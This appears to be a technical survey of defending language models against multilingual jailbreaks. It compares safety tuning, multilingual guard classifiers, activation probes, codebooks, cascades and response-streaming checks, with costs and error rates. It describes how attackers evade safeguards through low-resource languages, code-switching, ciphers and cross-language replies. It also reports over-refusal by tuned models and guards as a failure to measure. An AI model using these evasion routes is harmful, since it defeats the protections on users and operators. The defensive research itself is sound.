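Safety training in English alone does not reliably protect a model in other languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* compared DPO on different mixtures of 12 European languages, with 2,889 examples for English. According to the project page of NASK, a Polish research institute, English-only training left notably higher attack success rates in lower-resource languages, particularly on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Balanced training in all 12 languages gave the lowest average rate.

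Protection transferred best between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. An operator without safety data in Shona could therefore try training on isiZulu, another Bantu language, although results from European languages may not apply to Bantu ones. The operator would still need Shona prompts to test whether the training worked.

Another gap is whether tuning protects a model against kinds of attack it was not trained on. The main tests of E-Proxy, MCD and MLC all use plain harmful requests. A model can refuse those and still comply when a jailbreak is added, as GPT-4o did in Bengali when Atil and colleagues tested it. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a safety prompt alone is ineffective against other kinds of jailbreak. Code-switched and romanised prompts also need their own tests.

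All of these methods mainly transfer a notion of harm learned in English to other languages. *MPO* defends this by arguing that safety guidelines are universal. That is reasonable for requests about bombs or stolen identities, but not for a slur or euphemism that exists only in Hausa, because English safety training has no equivalent to transfer. Oppong and colleagues argue that future safety training should include expressions of harm rooted in local cultures. Tuning data therefore needs some prompts that speakers wrote in their own language.

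### What tuning can damage

Over-refusal remains poorly measured. The exams used to test E-Proxy and MLC would detect a model that refuses everything, but exam questions rarely resemble the borderline requests that a safety-tuned model is most likely to refuse wrongly. A model could keep its exam score and still refuse to tell a Bengali speaker how to store pesticides safely. Before release, the operator should compare refusals by the tuned and untuned models on matched harmless prompts in every language.

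Tuning affects general ability differently across models. With MLC, Qwen lost 2.5 points on the multilingual exam, while Gemma gained 5.4. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* reports only minor losses of knowledge and fluency in larger models, and finds that multilingual training could improve safety without lowering general exam scores. Tuning therefore does not always cause losses as severe as those on Llama 3 8B.

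Tuning on poor translations can teach the model to refuse harmless requests. If an operator paired MultiJail's mistranslation "warm a car" with a refusal, the model would learn to refuse a question about starting a car in winter. Discarding doubtful translations helps, as Bu and colleagues did, but it may remove the most examples from the languages where they are most needed.

Even training on refusals can make a model less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* describes an attempt to train three small open models to copy the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini, using about 28,000 multilingual prompts. The training reduced safety on MultiJail. In Bu and colleagues' tests, SDRRL raised the success rate of English attacks on Gemma from 1.3% to 33.7%. An operator should therefore retest the model in English as well as in the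 other languages.

For models that reason in writing before they answer, translating only the prompts in the training data may not be enough. Al Sahili (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, found that translating the written reasoning in the training examples worked better than English-only training, often even in English tests. This result comes from a small five-week project.

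### Access and retraining

The operator's access to the model limits the choice of method. A developer's tuning service that accepts pairs of prompts and answers would be enough for translated safety data or E-Proxy. MCD and MLC also use the model's internal activations during training, so they require an open-weight model or the developer's cooperation. Even after training, a soft prompt can only be used with a system that accepts vectors as input, and an ordinary text interface doesn't.

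Bu and colleagues trained all the weights of their models on eight high-end GPUs. Their method used about 1.8 million tokens of training data, compared with 0.6 million for English DPO and about 15 million for MPO. This is a modest amount of data, but the operator has to repeat the training for each new model. A soft prompt also works only with the model it was trained for, because other models represent tokens with different vectors.

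Later training for other purposes can undo the protection. Zhang, Guo and colleagues cite a finding by Poppi and colleagues that fine-tuning a model on harmful English examples also makes it unsafe in other languages. An operator that customises a model should therefore repeat the safety tests in every language after each round of training, even if the new data is entirely in English.

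## Training a guard that reads the original language

A translate-then-filter pipeline needs a working translator every time a user sends a prompt. The main alternative is to translate the training data once and train a guard on it, so that the guard can classify prompts in their original language. Translation errors in that data still affect what the guard learns, but developers can look for them before release, using checks that would be too slow for live traffic.

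### Fine-tuning a language model as a guard

Most multilingual guards start as general language models that already understand the languages. Shan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *SEALGuard*, built such a guard for English, Chinese, Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Burmese and Tagalog. They collected about 29,600 English prompts and translated them into the other nine languages with Google Translate. They put each prompt into a template containing a list of the kinds of unsafe content and an instruction to begin the answer with "safe" or "unsafe". Then they used LoRA to train a 7-billion-parameter model made for Southeast Asian languages to give the correct first word.

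Training used only 5% of the collection, or about 1,480 English prompts and their translations. It raised the share of harmful test prompts the model caught from 15% to 97%, and a smaller version with 1.5 billion parameters did almost as well. The larger guard's precision of 98.9% implies a false positive rate of about 0.6%.

Shan and colleagues ran existing guards on the same prompts:

| Harmful prompts caught (%) | Plain requests, English | Plain requests, nine other languages | Jailbreaks, all ten languages |
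|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.8 | 49.6 | 41.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 59.7 | 29.4 | 21.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Llama Guard 3 8B lost 9 points on plain requests outside English, although it officially supports only one of the nine languages, Thai. Its 18-point loss on jailbreaks reflects both language and jailbreak wording, because it compares plain English requests with jailbreaks in all ten languages, including English. The 1B version looks unaffected by language only because it was guessing. Its precision was 36%, the same as the share of harmful prompts in the test.

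SEALGuard's reported scores are probably higher than it would get on live traffic. The researchers trained and tested it on the same collection, in which all the harmless prompts came from one set of everyday instructions and the harmful ones from other datasets. A guard could therefore do well partly by recognising the style of each dataset. The researchers also used the same nine kinds of jailbreak in training and testing, and tested no language outside the ten.

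PolyGuard uses the same approach on a larger scale. Kumar and colleagues trained models with 0.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. About three quarters of the examples were machine translations and the rest were real conversations. On the paper's own benchmark, the 7B guard had an F1 of 87 for detecting harmful prompts, compared with 68 for Llama Guard 3 8B. Removing poor translations from the training data did not consistently help.

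The larger PolyGuard models seem to perform better on languages absent from their training. On MultiJail, the 7B guard's F1 fell from 94 in English to 86 in the other nine languages, while the 0.5B guard's fell from 94 to 74. Four of the nine (Vietnamese, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) are not among the 17 that PolyGuard was trained on, and the larger model probably learned more of them in pretraining. Code-switching lowered F1 on a set of attacks by 10 points for the 0.5B guard and 6 points for the 7B guard.

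### Translating both harmful and harmless examples

If developers translate only the harmful examples, the guard may learn to treat a foreign language as a sign of harm. This happened in an early version of HaloGuard, which labelled the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" unsafe with near certainty. For the released version, described in *HaloGuard 1.0*, the developers wrote a harmless counterpart to each type of harmful request, keeping the topic and alarming words but changing the intent. They then translated both the harmful and harmless requests into 46 languages and trained guards with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters on about 1.2 million examples.

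Automatic checks removed many bad translations. The developers added one that compared each output with a list of typical refusals after they found a translator's refusal in Swahili stored as a harmless prompt. Another removed text that repeated itself, which made up over 27% of one translator's Yoruba output. A language model also checked whether harmful requests had kept their meaning, but in a trial it wrongly rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations, so the developers turned this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. Requests in those languages that had lost their harmful meaning in translation could therefore stay in the data labelled as harmful, which would teach the guard to flag innocent text.

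Despite the balanced design, the released guards flag many harmless prompts:

| | Harmless flagged, 0.8B (%) | Harmless flagged, 4B (%) | Harmful missed, 0.8B (%) | Harmful missed, 4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1 | 16.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5 | 17.6 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Arabic-script | 22.9 | 17.8 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| European and Semitic | 16.2 | 12.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
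| Indic | 68.5 | 60.7 | 5.8 | 9.3 |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7 | 52.6 | 8.7 | 12.0 |

These figures are much higher than the 4.3% false positive rate that the developers report for the 0.8B guard on seven English benchmarks. Part of the difference comes from the test itself, since the rate here is 22.1% even in English. By that standard, the rates for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and the Arabic-script group are normal, and only the last two groups in the table stand out.

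Those two groups may each contain a single language. The overall averages in *HaloGuard 1.0* match a simple average over the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, where Hindi is the only Indic language and Thai the only Southeast Asian one. If each group does contain one language, the results don't cover Bengali, Tamil or Burmese. The table also has no row for the seven African languages in the training data, so it gives operators serving Hausa speakers no error rates.

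At a false-positive rate of 68.5%, someone who sends two harmless prompts has a 90% chance of at least one wrong flag. The rate for everyday messages may be lower, because some of the benchmark's prompts come from adversarial data. Harmful examples made up 28.7% and 30.1% of the Indic and Southeast Asian training data, compared with 25.4% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, so the figures don't support the developers' explanation that the first two groups had too few harmful examples. An operator could raise the threshold in Hindi and Thai, after measuring how much this lowers recall.

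The training data also leaves out some common ways of writing. The developers told the translators to use each language's standard script and never to romanise Hindi, and each translated example uses only one language. HaloGuard therefore needs separate tests on romanised and code-switched messages.

### Training on a few languages to cover many

A guard doesn't always need training examples in every language it will read. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a guard on 13 languages to cover 100. They used XLM-R, an encoder, which turns text into a list of numbers instead of generating more text. XLM-R had already learned from text in 100 languages, so similar sentences in related languages tend to produce similar numbers.

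To choose the 13 languages, the researchers translated MultiJail into all 100 languages and averaged XLM-R's output for each. They sorted these averages into eight groups with a clustering algorithm and picked one or two high-resource languages from each group. They then translated Aegis 2.0, a set of about 30,000 labelled examples, into the chosen languages and trained the encoder to classify each text as safe or unsafe. The guard's two versions have about 280 million and 560 million parameters.

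On six benchmarks, the larger version averaged an F1 of 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in 11 languages absent from the safety training, including Hausa, Javanese, Pashto and Sinhala. The narrow range suggests that the guard's training carries over well to new languages. However, two of the six benchmarks, HarmBench and StrongReject, consist of harmful requests. Unless the researchers added harmless prompts, a guard that flagged everything would score 100 on both.

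JailbreakBench is more informative because half of its 200 prompts are harmless, so a guard that flags every prompt would get an F1 of 66.7. The larger CREST model scored 78.1 in English, 71.5 in Hausa and 68.6 in Thai, where it barely beat that baseline. Its high averages therefore don't show that it can separate borderline harmless requests from harmful ones.

Clustering may matter less than having several training languages. A model trained only on Chinese averaged 85.8 on six East and Southeast Asian languages, and one trained only on Hindi averaged 85.1. A model trained on both reached 87.4. The choice of training language mattered more in six Indic languages, where Hindi training gave 86.3 and Chinese training 82.7.

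Translating training data into the target language helped little in the two cases Bansal and Mishra tried. A model trained on Hindi scored 86.1 in Sindhi, compared with 85.6 for one trained on Sindhi. In Assamese, training on the language itself raised the score by less than a point. For a language with a well-resourced relative, an operator may gain more by paying speakers to write test prompts than by translating more training data. However, nearly all of these results come from machine-translated tests. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of prompts about regional norms that were not translated, the larger CREST model scored 56.8, compared with 69.4 for the smaller version.

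Jiang and colleagues tried to make the classifier ignore language altogether. For their detector, MLJailDe, they translated English prompts into ten low-resource languages, translated the results back and discarded those whose meaning had changed. They kept a translated jailbreak only if it still worked on a language model. They then trained a small encoder to minimise:

*L* = λ*L*<sub>dist</sub> + (1 − λ)*L*<sub>class</sub>

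The first term, *L*<sub>dist</sub>, pulls the representations of jailbreaks together, whatever their language, and pushes them away from those of harmless prompts. *L*<sub>class</sub> penalises wrong labels and gives more weight to jailbreaks, which were the smaller class. The constant λ is 0.55.

MLJailDe had an F1 of 98.5% in its training languages and an average of 97.1% in languages it had not seen. But the whole dataset grew from 600 English prompts to only 2,232 harmless examples and 1,239 jailbreaks. The main test had 60 prompts per language, half of them harmless. Even if the detector flagged none of the 30 harmless prompts, its true false positive rate could be about 10%. It also learned from prompts written to bypass safeguards, so the scores may not apply to harmful requests that make no such attempt.

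### Classifying the protected model's internal representations

The protected model already turns each prompt into internal representations before it answers, and a small classifier can use these directly. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, did this with Llama 3.3 70B. They first looked for the layer where a sentence's representation depends least on its language. For English sentences *e* and their translations *l*, they scored each layer by:

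*U* = average of cos(*e*<sub>i</sub>, *l*<sub>i</sub>) − average of cos(*e*<sub>i</sub>, *l*<sub>j</sub>), with *i* ≠ *j*

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A high score means a sentence is much closer to its own translation than to unrelated sentences. Layer 57 of 81 scored highest. In toxicity tests, a classifier using this layer was 73% accurate, compared with 59% for one using the last layer.

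The researchers trained the classifier on 2,800 labelled English prompts and their translations. These covered 29 natural languages and eight ciphers or other encodings. The training left the 70B model unchanged, and the classifier adds almost no delay. The table compares its accuracy with that of the 7B PolyGuard:

| Accuracy (%) | OmniGuard | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource languages | 88.3 | 94.5 |
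| Low-resource languages | 85.6 | 79.2 |
| Ciphers and other encodings | 73.1 | 21.3 |

In a separate test on languages and encodings outside the training data, OmniGuard averaged 81.9%, compared with 75.1% for a version of PolyGuard trained further on the same languages as OmniGuard.

Part of OmniGuard's lead may come from flagging more prompts, both harmful and harmless. Another classifier in the comparison flagged almost nothing, and its accuracy was close to 0% on HarmBench but about 50% on two toxicity datasets. So HarmBench must have contained only harmful prompts, while about half the toxicity examples were harmless. OmniGuard beat PolyGuard by 23 points on the translated HarmBench prompts but trailed it by one to two points on the two toxicity datasets. Verma and colleagues report accuracy, which isn't enough to work out the false positive rate.

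This method has an important advantage over a translation pipeline: the classifier and the protected model use the same interpretation of the prompt. OmniGuard was generally more accurate in languages where Llama could also tell whether a text was positive or negative. It is therefore probably worst at detecting harmful prompts in the languages where the model is also least able to answer them usefully. But its success with a 70B model may not carry over to smaller ones. Oppong and colleagues found that, in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, little of the signal that marks harmful prompts in English reappeared in four African languages.

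The operator needs access to the model's internal representations, which commercial services don't normally provide. If the operator switches to a new model, they also need to train a new classifier, because the new model's representations will differ.

### Comparing prompts with known attacks

A semantic codebook needs neither a trained classifier nor access to the protected model. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, collected 13,811 harmful English prompts and converted each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They used BGE-M3, a multilingual model that gives similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings in different languages. For each new prompt *x*, the filter calculates:

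*s*(*x*) = max<sub>c</sub> cos(*f*(*x*), *c*)

Here *f*(*x*) is the prompt's embedding and *c* ranges over the embeddings in the codebook. The filter blocks the prompt if its similarity to the closest known attack reaches a threshold.

The table shows recall with thresholds set for a false positive rate of 1%. Ranges cover two translation systems.

| Harmful prompts caught (%) | English | Russian | Chinese | Arabic |
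|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-Guard, a prompt-injection dataset | 91.9 | 82.9–85.3 | 80.1–87.7 | 78.5–82.3 |
| The dataset that supplied the codebook | 25.6 | 22.2 | 21.6–22.8 | 20.1–21.1 |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0 | 14.0–18.0 | 17.0–21.0 | 17.0–21.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 3.3 | 5.2–5.8 | 4.5–5.3 | 6.1–6.4 |

Recall across languages ranged from 78.5% to 91.9% on the first dataset and from 3.3% to 6.4% on the last, Aegis 2.0. Language explains little of this difference, since English had the highest recall on the first dataset and the lowest on Aegis 2.0. Many attacks in the first dataset follow familiar templates, while the harmful requests in Aegis 2.0 are more varied. None of the languages tested is low-resource, so the results don't show whether BGE-M3 would place a Hausa attack close to its English equivalent.

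Alanova and colleagues also report that the filter prevented 96% of successful attacks that used prompts from the codebook's source dataset. A filter that catches about a quarter of harmful prompts is very unlikely to prevent that many, so the figure probably comes from a much lower threshold. In another of their tests on this dataset, the filter caught 98% of English attacks but also flagged 80% of harmless prompts. Adding more known attacks to the codebook raised both rates.

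A codebook can still help against an attack that many people copy, because the operator can add a new template as soon as someone reports it, and the filter may then detect translations of it. But a codebook can't replace a guard that has learned what makes a request harmful.

### Comparing original and translated text on the same data

Three studies allow a comparison between translating text and classifying the original, although none was designed to compare complete jailbreak defences. Translation usually performed better in Bell and colleagues' study of toxic comments, while the comparison of X-Guard with Llama Guard 3 gave mixed results.

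The third comparison comes from Bansal and Mishra, who tested CREST on IndicSafe, a set of prompts in Indian languages that reflect local norms, and on an English translation of it:

| F1 on IndicSafe | Original languages | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| CREST, smaller version | 80.5 | 83.7 |
| CREST, larger version | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| WalledGuard, English only | – | 88.1 |
| PolyGuard 7B | – | 91.4 |

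Translation improved both CREST models by about three F1 points. It also allowed the use of stronger guards that don't support most of the languages tested, which brought a larger gain. These results favour translation for an operator that has a good translator but no strong guard for its users' languages. But F1 doesn't show how many harmless prompts each method blocked, and the tests covered only Indian languages.

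PolyGuard's results suggest how much translation could help at best. On an English safety dataset, the 7B guard had an F1 of 87.9 on the original text and 83.0 on translations into other languages. Perfect translation back into English would therefore raise its F1 by about five points. The 0.5B guard would gain about 12 points, so translation would help more if an operator can only run a small guard. In practice, translation errors would reduce these gains.

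None of the three studies reports recall on jailbreak prompts at a fixed false positive rate, which is the comparison an operator most needs. The operator can make that comparison by running both defences on the same prompts, including some that native speakers wrote in their own language.

### Checking the response

A guard that checks the model's response can catch an attack that a prompt filter missed, because the attacker controls the wording of the prompt but has less control over the answer. An attacker may hide the purpose of a request in slang, a story or several earlier messages, but an answer that helps the attacker usually has to state the dangerous information clearly. The answer may also be easier to translate or classify than the prompt, since models tend to write in a standard form of the language with few spelling mistakes.

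Suppose a prompt guard catches 700 of 1,000 harmful prompts and the protected model gives harmful answers to half of the remaining 300. A response guard with a recall of 60% would stop 90 of those 150 answers, and 60 would reach the attacker. If both guards are weak in the same language or on the same subject, the response guard will catch fewer. False positives also add up. If the prompt guard wrongly blocks 2% of harmless prompts and the response guard wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless answers that follow, about 3% of harmless requests will go unanswered.

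Atil and colleagues tested two simple defences in ten languages: a safety prompt telling the model to avoid harmful content, and small classifiers that checked its responses. Both could be effective, but the results varied with the language and the protected model. Li, Xu and colleagues' written safety prompt also helped some models much more than others. A safety prompt is easy to try, but it depends on the protected model recognising the attack and following the instruction, whereas a response classifier can work even when the model does neither.

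Many multilingual guards, as released, can't judge a model's responses. SEALGuard and HaloGuard classify only prompts, while PolyGuard can judge a prompt and response together. A guard needs both because "yes, twice a day" may be harmless advice or dangerous encouragement, depending on the question. Responses also seem harder to classify. On PolyGuardPrompts, PolyGuard's 7B model had an F1 of 87 for prompts and 74 for responses, and its 0.5B model had 84 and 67. Part of the gap may come from a difference in the proportion of harmful examples, which affects F1.

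An attacker can try to get past a response guard by asking the protected model to answer in a cipher or another language. The guard must then recognise harm in a form that may be absent from its training data. Tests of the guard should therefore include prompts in one language that ask for an answer in another. An operator can also limit the risk by allowing replies only in languages in which it has tested the guard, and by blocking encoded text where the service doesn't need it.

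## Delay, price and the order in which to run the defences

Every defence adds some mix of delay, expense and preparation. An operator who combines several can limit the total by running some on every prompt and others only when needed.

| Defence | Extra work for each prompt | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Translate-then-filter | A translation, then a guard call that can't start until the translation is ready | Translation fees or hardware |
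| Multilingual guard | One guard call | Training, unless the operator uses an existing guard |
| Perplexity filter | One pass through a scoring model, or almost nothing if the protected model supplies the probabilities | A threshold for each language |
| Adversarial tuning | None | Training, repeated for each new model |
| Detector on internal representations | Almost none | Access to the protected model's internals, and training for each new model |

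### Measured times

Wang and colleagues observe that most evaluations of guards focus on how many attacks they stop, and often overlook delay and graphics processor (GPU) use.

Verma and colleagues timed seven guards on one GPU, using AdvBench prompts in four languages and one encoding. If their totals cover all 520 prompts, Llama Guard 3 took about 168 ms per prompt and PolyGuard 788 ms. The two are similar in size, so much of the gap probably comes from the length of the verdict each generates. DuoGuard, with about 1 billion parameters, took 9 ms. OmniGuard took less than 0.1 ms because it reuses representations that the protected model computes anyway.

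General language models take much longer to check a prompt than a small detector does. Jiang and colleagues tested detectors on prompts averaging 1,526 tokens. Their own small detector, MLJailDe, processed 38 prompts a second, or one every 26 ms. GPT-4o mini took about 1.3 seconds per prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 6 seconds and GPT-5 about 14 seconds. But MLJailDe accepts at most 512 tokens, so part of its speed comes from ignoring most of a long prompt.

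These two sets of times were measured on different hardware and with prompts of different lengths. For this reason, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) warns against directly comparing published guard speeds. Operators should time each candidate on their own hardware, with prompts of typical length.

Hosted translation usually takes a few hundred milliseconds. Language IO's *API rate limits and load testing* gives an average of 700 ms for the company's translation service, with one request in 100 taking longer than 1,125 ms. Language identification takes another 167 ms on average. Microsoft's *service limits* gives a typical response time of 150 to 300 ms for texts of up to 100 characters, but says a response can take as long as 15 seconds. A pipeline therefore needs a time limit, after which it treats the translation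 as failed.

### A delay budget

Suppose a guard takes 80 ms, translation takes 400 ms, and 20% of prompts are not in English. English prompts wait 80 ms and the others wait 480 ms, so the mean delay is:

0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 480 = 160 ms

No user waits the mean delay of 160 ms. People who write in languages other than English wait six times as long as English speakers, and an operator who monitors only the mean won't notice. The median is even less informative, because it stays at 80 ms however slow the translator becomes. Operators should therefore track delay separately for each language, including the slowest few per cent of requests.

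Language identification can slow responses for everyone. If the pipeline used a hosted identifier that took 167 ms, English speakers would wait 247 ms instead of 80 ms. Running a small identifier on the operator's own server avoids most of this added delay.

### What translation costs

Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation pricing* lists standard translation at $20 per million characters, after a small free allowance. A 300-character prompt costs $0.006 to translate. If a service receives a million such prompts a month and translates the 20% that are not in English, it pays about $1,200. AWS's *Amazon Translate pricing* lists $15 per million characters, which would reduce the bill to $900.

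How a pipeline calls the service can affect the bill more than the listed price does. Google Cloud doesn't charge extra for identifying the language of text that it also translates, but it bills a separate identification request like a translation. Sending all one million prompts for identification first would cost about $6,000, five times as much as translating the non-English ones. Microsoft doesn't bill for identification, but it may restrict customers who use it far more than translation.

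Sending conversation history to the translator also raises the cost. A translator that receives earlier messages loses less context, but the operator pays for those messages again each time. In a conversation with ten user messages of 300 characters, translating each message once costs $0.06. Sending the whole history with every new message brings the total to 16,500 characters and $0.33. The operator can limit this cost by sending only the last few messages and storing earlier translations for the guard.

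A custom translator could handle local slang better, but it costs more. Google Cloud charges at most $300 to train one, then $80 per million characters for the first 250 million each month. The example service would pay $4,800 a month instead of $1,200.

### Why some languages cost more at every model call

The guard, the scoring model and the protected model all do work for every token, so a language that the tokeniser splits into more pieces costs more to process. The table uses the characters per token from the earlier perplexity illustration and keeps the prompt and answer lengths the same in each case. It assumes the protected model generates 50 tokens per second.

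| | English | Poorly covered language, in fragments | Poorly covered language, in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters per token | 4 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Tokens in a 300-character prompt | 75 | 133 | 400 |
| Tokens in a 1,200-character answer | 300 | 533 | 1,600 |
| Time to generate the answer | 6 s | 11 s | 32 s |

The effect on delay is greatest for answers, because models generate tokens one at a time but can process a prompt's tokens together. Tokenisers with larger vocabularies narrow these gaps.

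Splitting also uses up a guard's input limit. A guard that accepts 512 tokens can take about 2,050 characters of the English text but only 384 characters of the byte-split text. The operator has to cut longer prompts or pay for several guard calls. Bansal and Mishra removed texts of more than 512 tokens from the training and test data when they built CREST. This removed more examples in languages that split into many tokens, so the guard's scores don't show how well it handles long prompts in those languages.

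Google Cloud charges for translation by the character, even when a character takes up several bytes, so the fee doesn't follow the token count. Translating the byte-split prompt into English could cut about 325 tokens from a later model call. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, that saves about $0.0003, or a twentieth of the $0.006 translation fee, so saving tokens is a poor reason to translate prompts.

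### Running checks in parallel

Adversarial tuning adds no delay, so it can protect the model underneath all the other defences. In Google DeepMind's work on prompt injection, Shi and colleagues found that adversarial training could make a model harder to attack without noticeably reducing its performance on other tasks. They also concluded that it isn't enough by itself, because developers can't list every attack in advance, and recommended defences at every layer of the system.

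The operator can hide much of the delay that the other checks add by starting the protected model at the same time and holding back its answer until they finish. If the protected model needs 500 ms to produce its first words, a 480 ms translation and guard call adds no visible delay. The operator wastes some computation on answers that the checks then block. The protected model must not send emails or use other tools until the checks have finished, because the operator may be unable to undo those actions.

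In languages where the operator has tested the perplexity filter's threshold, the filter can run alongside the guard to detect adversarial suffixes and send high-scoring prompts for a closer check. The operator can also check for simple ciphers using Zychlinski and Kainan's count of characters per token. This takes even less extra computation, because the protected model's tokeniser has to process the prompt anyway.

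### Translating only when the guard is unsure

In a cascade, a check that uses little compute handles most prompts and sends doubtful ones to a check that uses more. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested this at Google DeepMind on requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, on Gemini's internal representations and gave it two thresholds. The system allows prompts that score at or below the lower threshold, blocks those at or above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model for the second check.

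Sending about 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either classifier alone, but the uncertainty was large. One version had a lower error rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and cost roughly a fiftieth as much.

Anthropic uses a slightly different design, in which the cheap classifier never blocks anything itself. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sent about 10% of traffic to a larger classifier and cost 5.4 times less to run than a single large classifier checking all traffic. Switching to a newer large classifier accounted for a threefold saving, so the cascade and related changes cut the remaining cost by a little under half.

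The saving grew when the researchers used a probe for the initial check and combined it with an external classifier for the closer check. This system used less than one-fortieth of the computation of the single large classifier and flagged only 0.05% of live traffic. Anthropic's earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased refusals by 0.38% and computation by 23.7%. These systems mainly target help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a guard that covers all kinds of harm would probably flag more.

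An operator can apply the same idea to translation by running a multilingual guard first and translating only the prompts it classifies with low confidence. Suppose both guards take 80 ms and 10% of non-English prompts need translation. Those prompts take 560 ms, compared with 480 ms in a pipeline that translates everything, but the mean for non-English users falls from 480 ms to 128 ms. The example service's monthly translation bill falls from $1,200 to about $120.

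This arrangement fails when the multilingual guard gives a harmful prompt, say in Hausa, a very low score, because the pipeline then never translates it. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and a change of language could similarly disrupt a guard's scores. The operator should set the lower threshold separately for each language by measuring how many known harmful prompts fall below it. In a language where the guard is untested or weak, it is safer to translate every prompt.

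### How combining defences changes recall and false positives

Suppose a multilingual guard and a translate-then-filter pipeline each have a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%. The operator can run both and block a prompt if either flags it, or only if both do. If their errors are independent, both miss 4% of harmful prompts (0.2 × 0.2), so blocking when either flags a prompt raises recall to 96% but nearly doubles the false positive rate. Requiring both flags almost eliminates false positives but reduces recall to 64%.

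For the cascade, suppose the guard's scores divide prompts as follows:

| | Block at once | Translate and check again | Pass at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.5% | 10% | 89.5% |

If the two defences make independent errors, the translation pipeline catches 80% of the harmful prompts in the middle column and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The cascade's recall is then 60% + 0.3 × 80% = 84%, and its false positive rate is 0.5% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.7%. Both figures are better than those of either defence alone.

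Real errors are rarely independent, because a prompt that confuses one defence often confuses another. Suppose the pipeline misses 60% of the harmful prompts that the guard misses, and flags half of the harmless prompts that the guard wrongly flags. Suppose too that, among the prompts the guard is unsure about, the pipeline catches only half the harmful ones and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. The overall accuracy of each defence stays the same, but the combinations perform differently:

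| | Recall, independent errors | False positives, independent errors | Recall, shared errors | False positives, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block if either flags | 96% | 4.0% | 88% | 3.0% |
| Block only if both flag | 64% | 0.04% | 72% | 1.0% |
| Translate only when unsure | 84% | 0.7% | 75% | 1.5% |

When the defences share errors, the cascade's recall falls below the guard's own 80%, and false positives fall only modestly. The operator would pay for translation and gain little from it. Blocking whenever either defence raises a flag still increases recall to 88%, but with a 3% false positive rate, nearly all flags would be wrong on a service where attacks are rare.

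### Why defences miss the same prompts

Defences built on the same translated data tend to miss the same prompts. Suppose a developer translates English safety examples into Yoruba with a translation service and trains a guard on the result. If the service never produces a certain Yoruba slang word for a drug, the guard isn't trained on it. If the operator then uses the same service to translate live prompts, the service may also mistranslate that word, and both defences would miss the prompt.

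The overlap can be hard to notice because different products often rely on the same few translation models. CREST used mBART-50 to translate some of its training data, and X-Guard's translator is a version of the same model. Many guards also take their labels from the same English datasets, so they share any gaps in those datasets.

An operator can measure the overlap by running both defences on harmful prompts written by native speakers. Test prompts from the same translators would hide it, because they leave out the wording that both defences miss. With 200 native speakers' prompts and two defences that each miss 20%, about 8 prompts would get past both if the errors were independent. If 24 get past both, as in the shared-error example, the second defence adds much less protection than its own recall implies.

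Defences that use different information should miss fewer of the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and external classifier detected partly different attacks and worked better together than separately. For a low-resource language, an operator could pair a translation pipeline with a detector on the protected model's internal representations, or with a guard trained partly on prompts written by speakers of that language.

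### Checking a response while it streams

A response guard has to run last, but most chat services stream answers, showing text as the model generates it. If the operator holds back the whole answer to check it, a user in the token example waits 6 seconds in English and 32 seconds in the byte-split language before seeing anything.

Cunningham and colleagues instead check the answer in batches of tokens during generation. Their guard judges each batch together with the prompt and the answer so far, reusing earlier computation to save time. Judging the prompt and answer together helps when an attacker has told the model to replace dangerous terms with harmless ones. In human testing, attackers found 2 serious jailbreaks in 226,000 queries against this guard, compared with 13 in 695,000 against separate prompt and response guards. The rate is about half, but with so few jailbreaks the difference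 could be due to chance. The combined guard cost about 50% more to run, before the later savings.

Checking an answer repeatedly raises the chance of a false positive. If a guard checks an answer 20 times and each check has an independent 0.1% chance of a wrong flag, about 2% of harmless answers will be wrongly flagged. As with a windowed perplexity filter, the operator should set the threshold from the highest score that each harmless answer reaches. Answers in languages that split into many tokens go through more checks, so those languages may need a higher threshold.

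To stop a single odd token from triggering a flag, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's score *z* over the last *M* tokens during training:

average score at token *t* = (*z*<sub>t</sub> + *z*<sub>t−1</sub> + … + *z*<sub>t−M+1</sub>) / *M*

They also train the probe to give more weight to the tokens that best indicate harm, so it can classify the beginning of an answer as harmless until later text changes its meaning.

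Translation makes streaming harder. Japanese and Turkish usually put the main verb at the end of a sentence, and that verb can also carry the negation. A guard that receives a translation of half a sentence may not be able to distinguish a recommendation from a warning. The pipeline therefore has to wait for a complete sentence, translate it and check it before showing it to the user.

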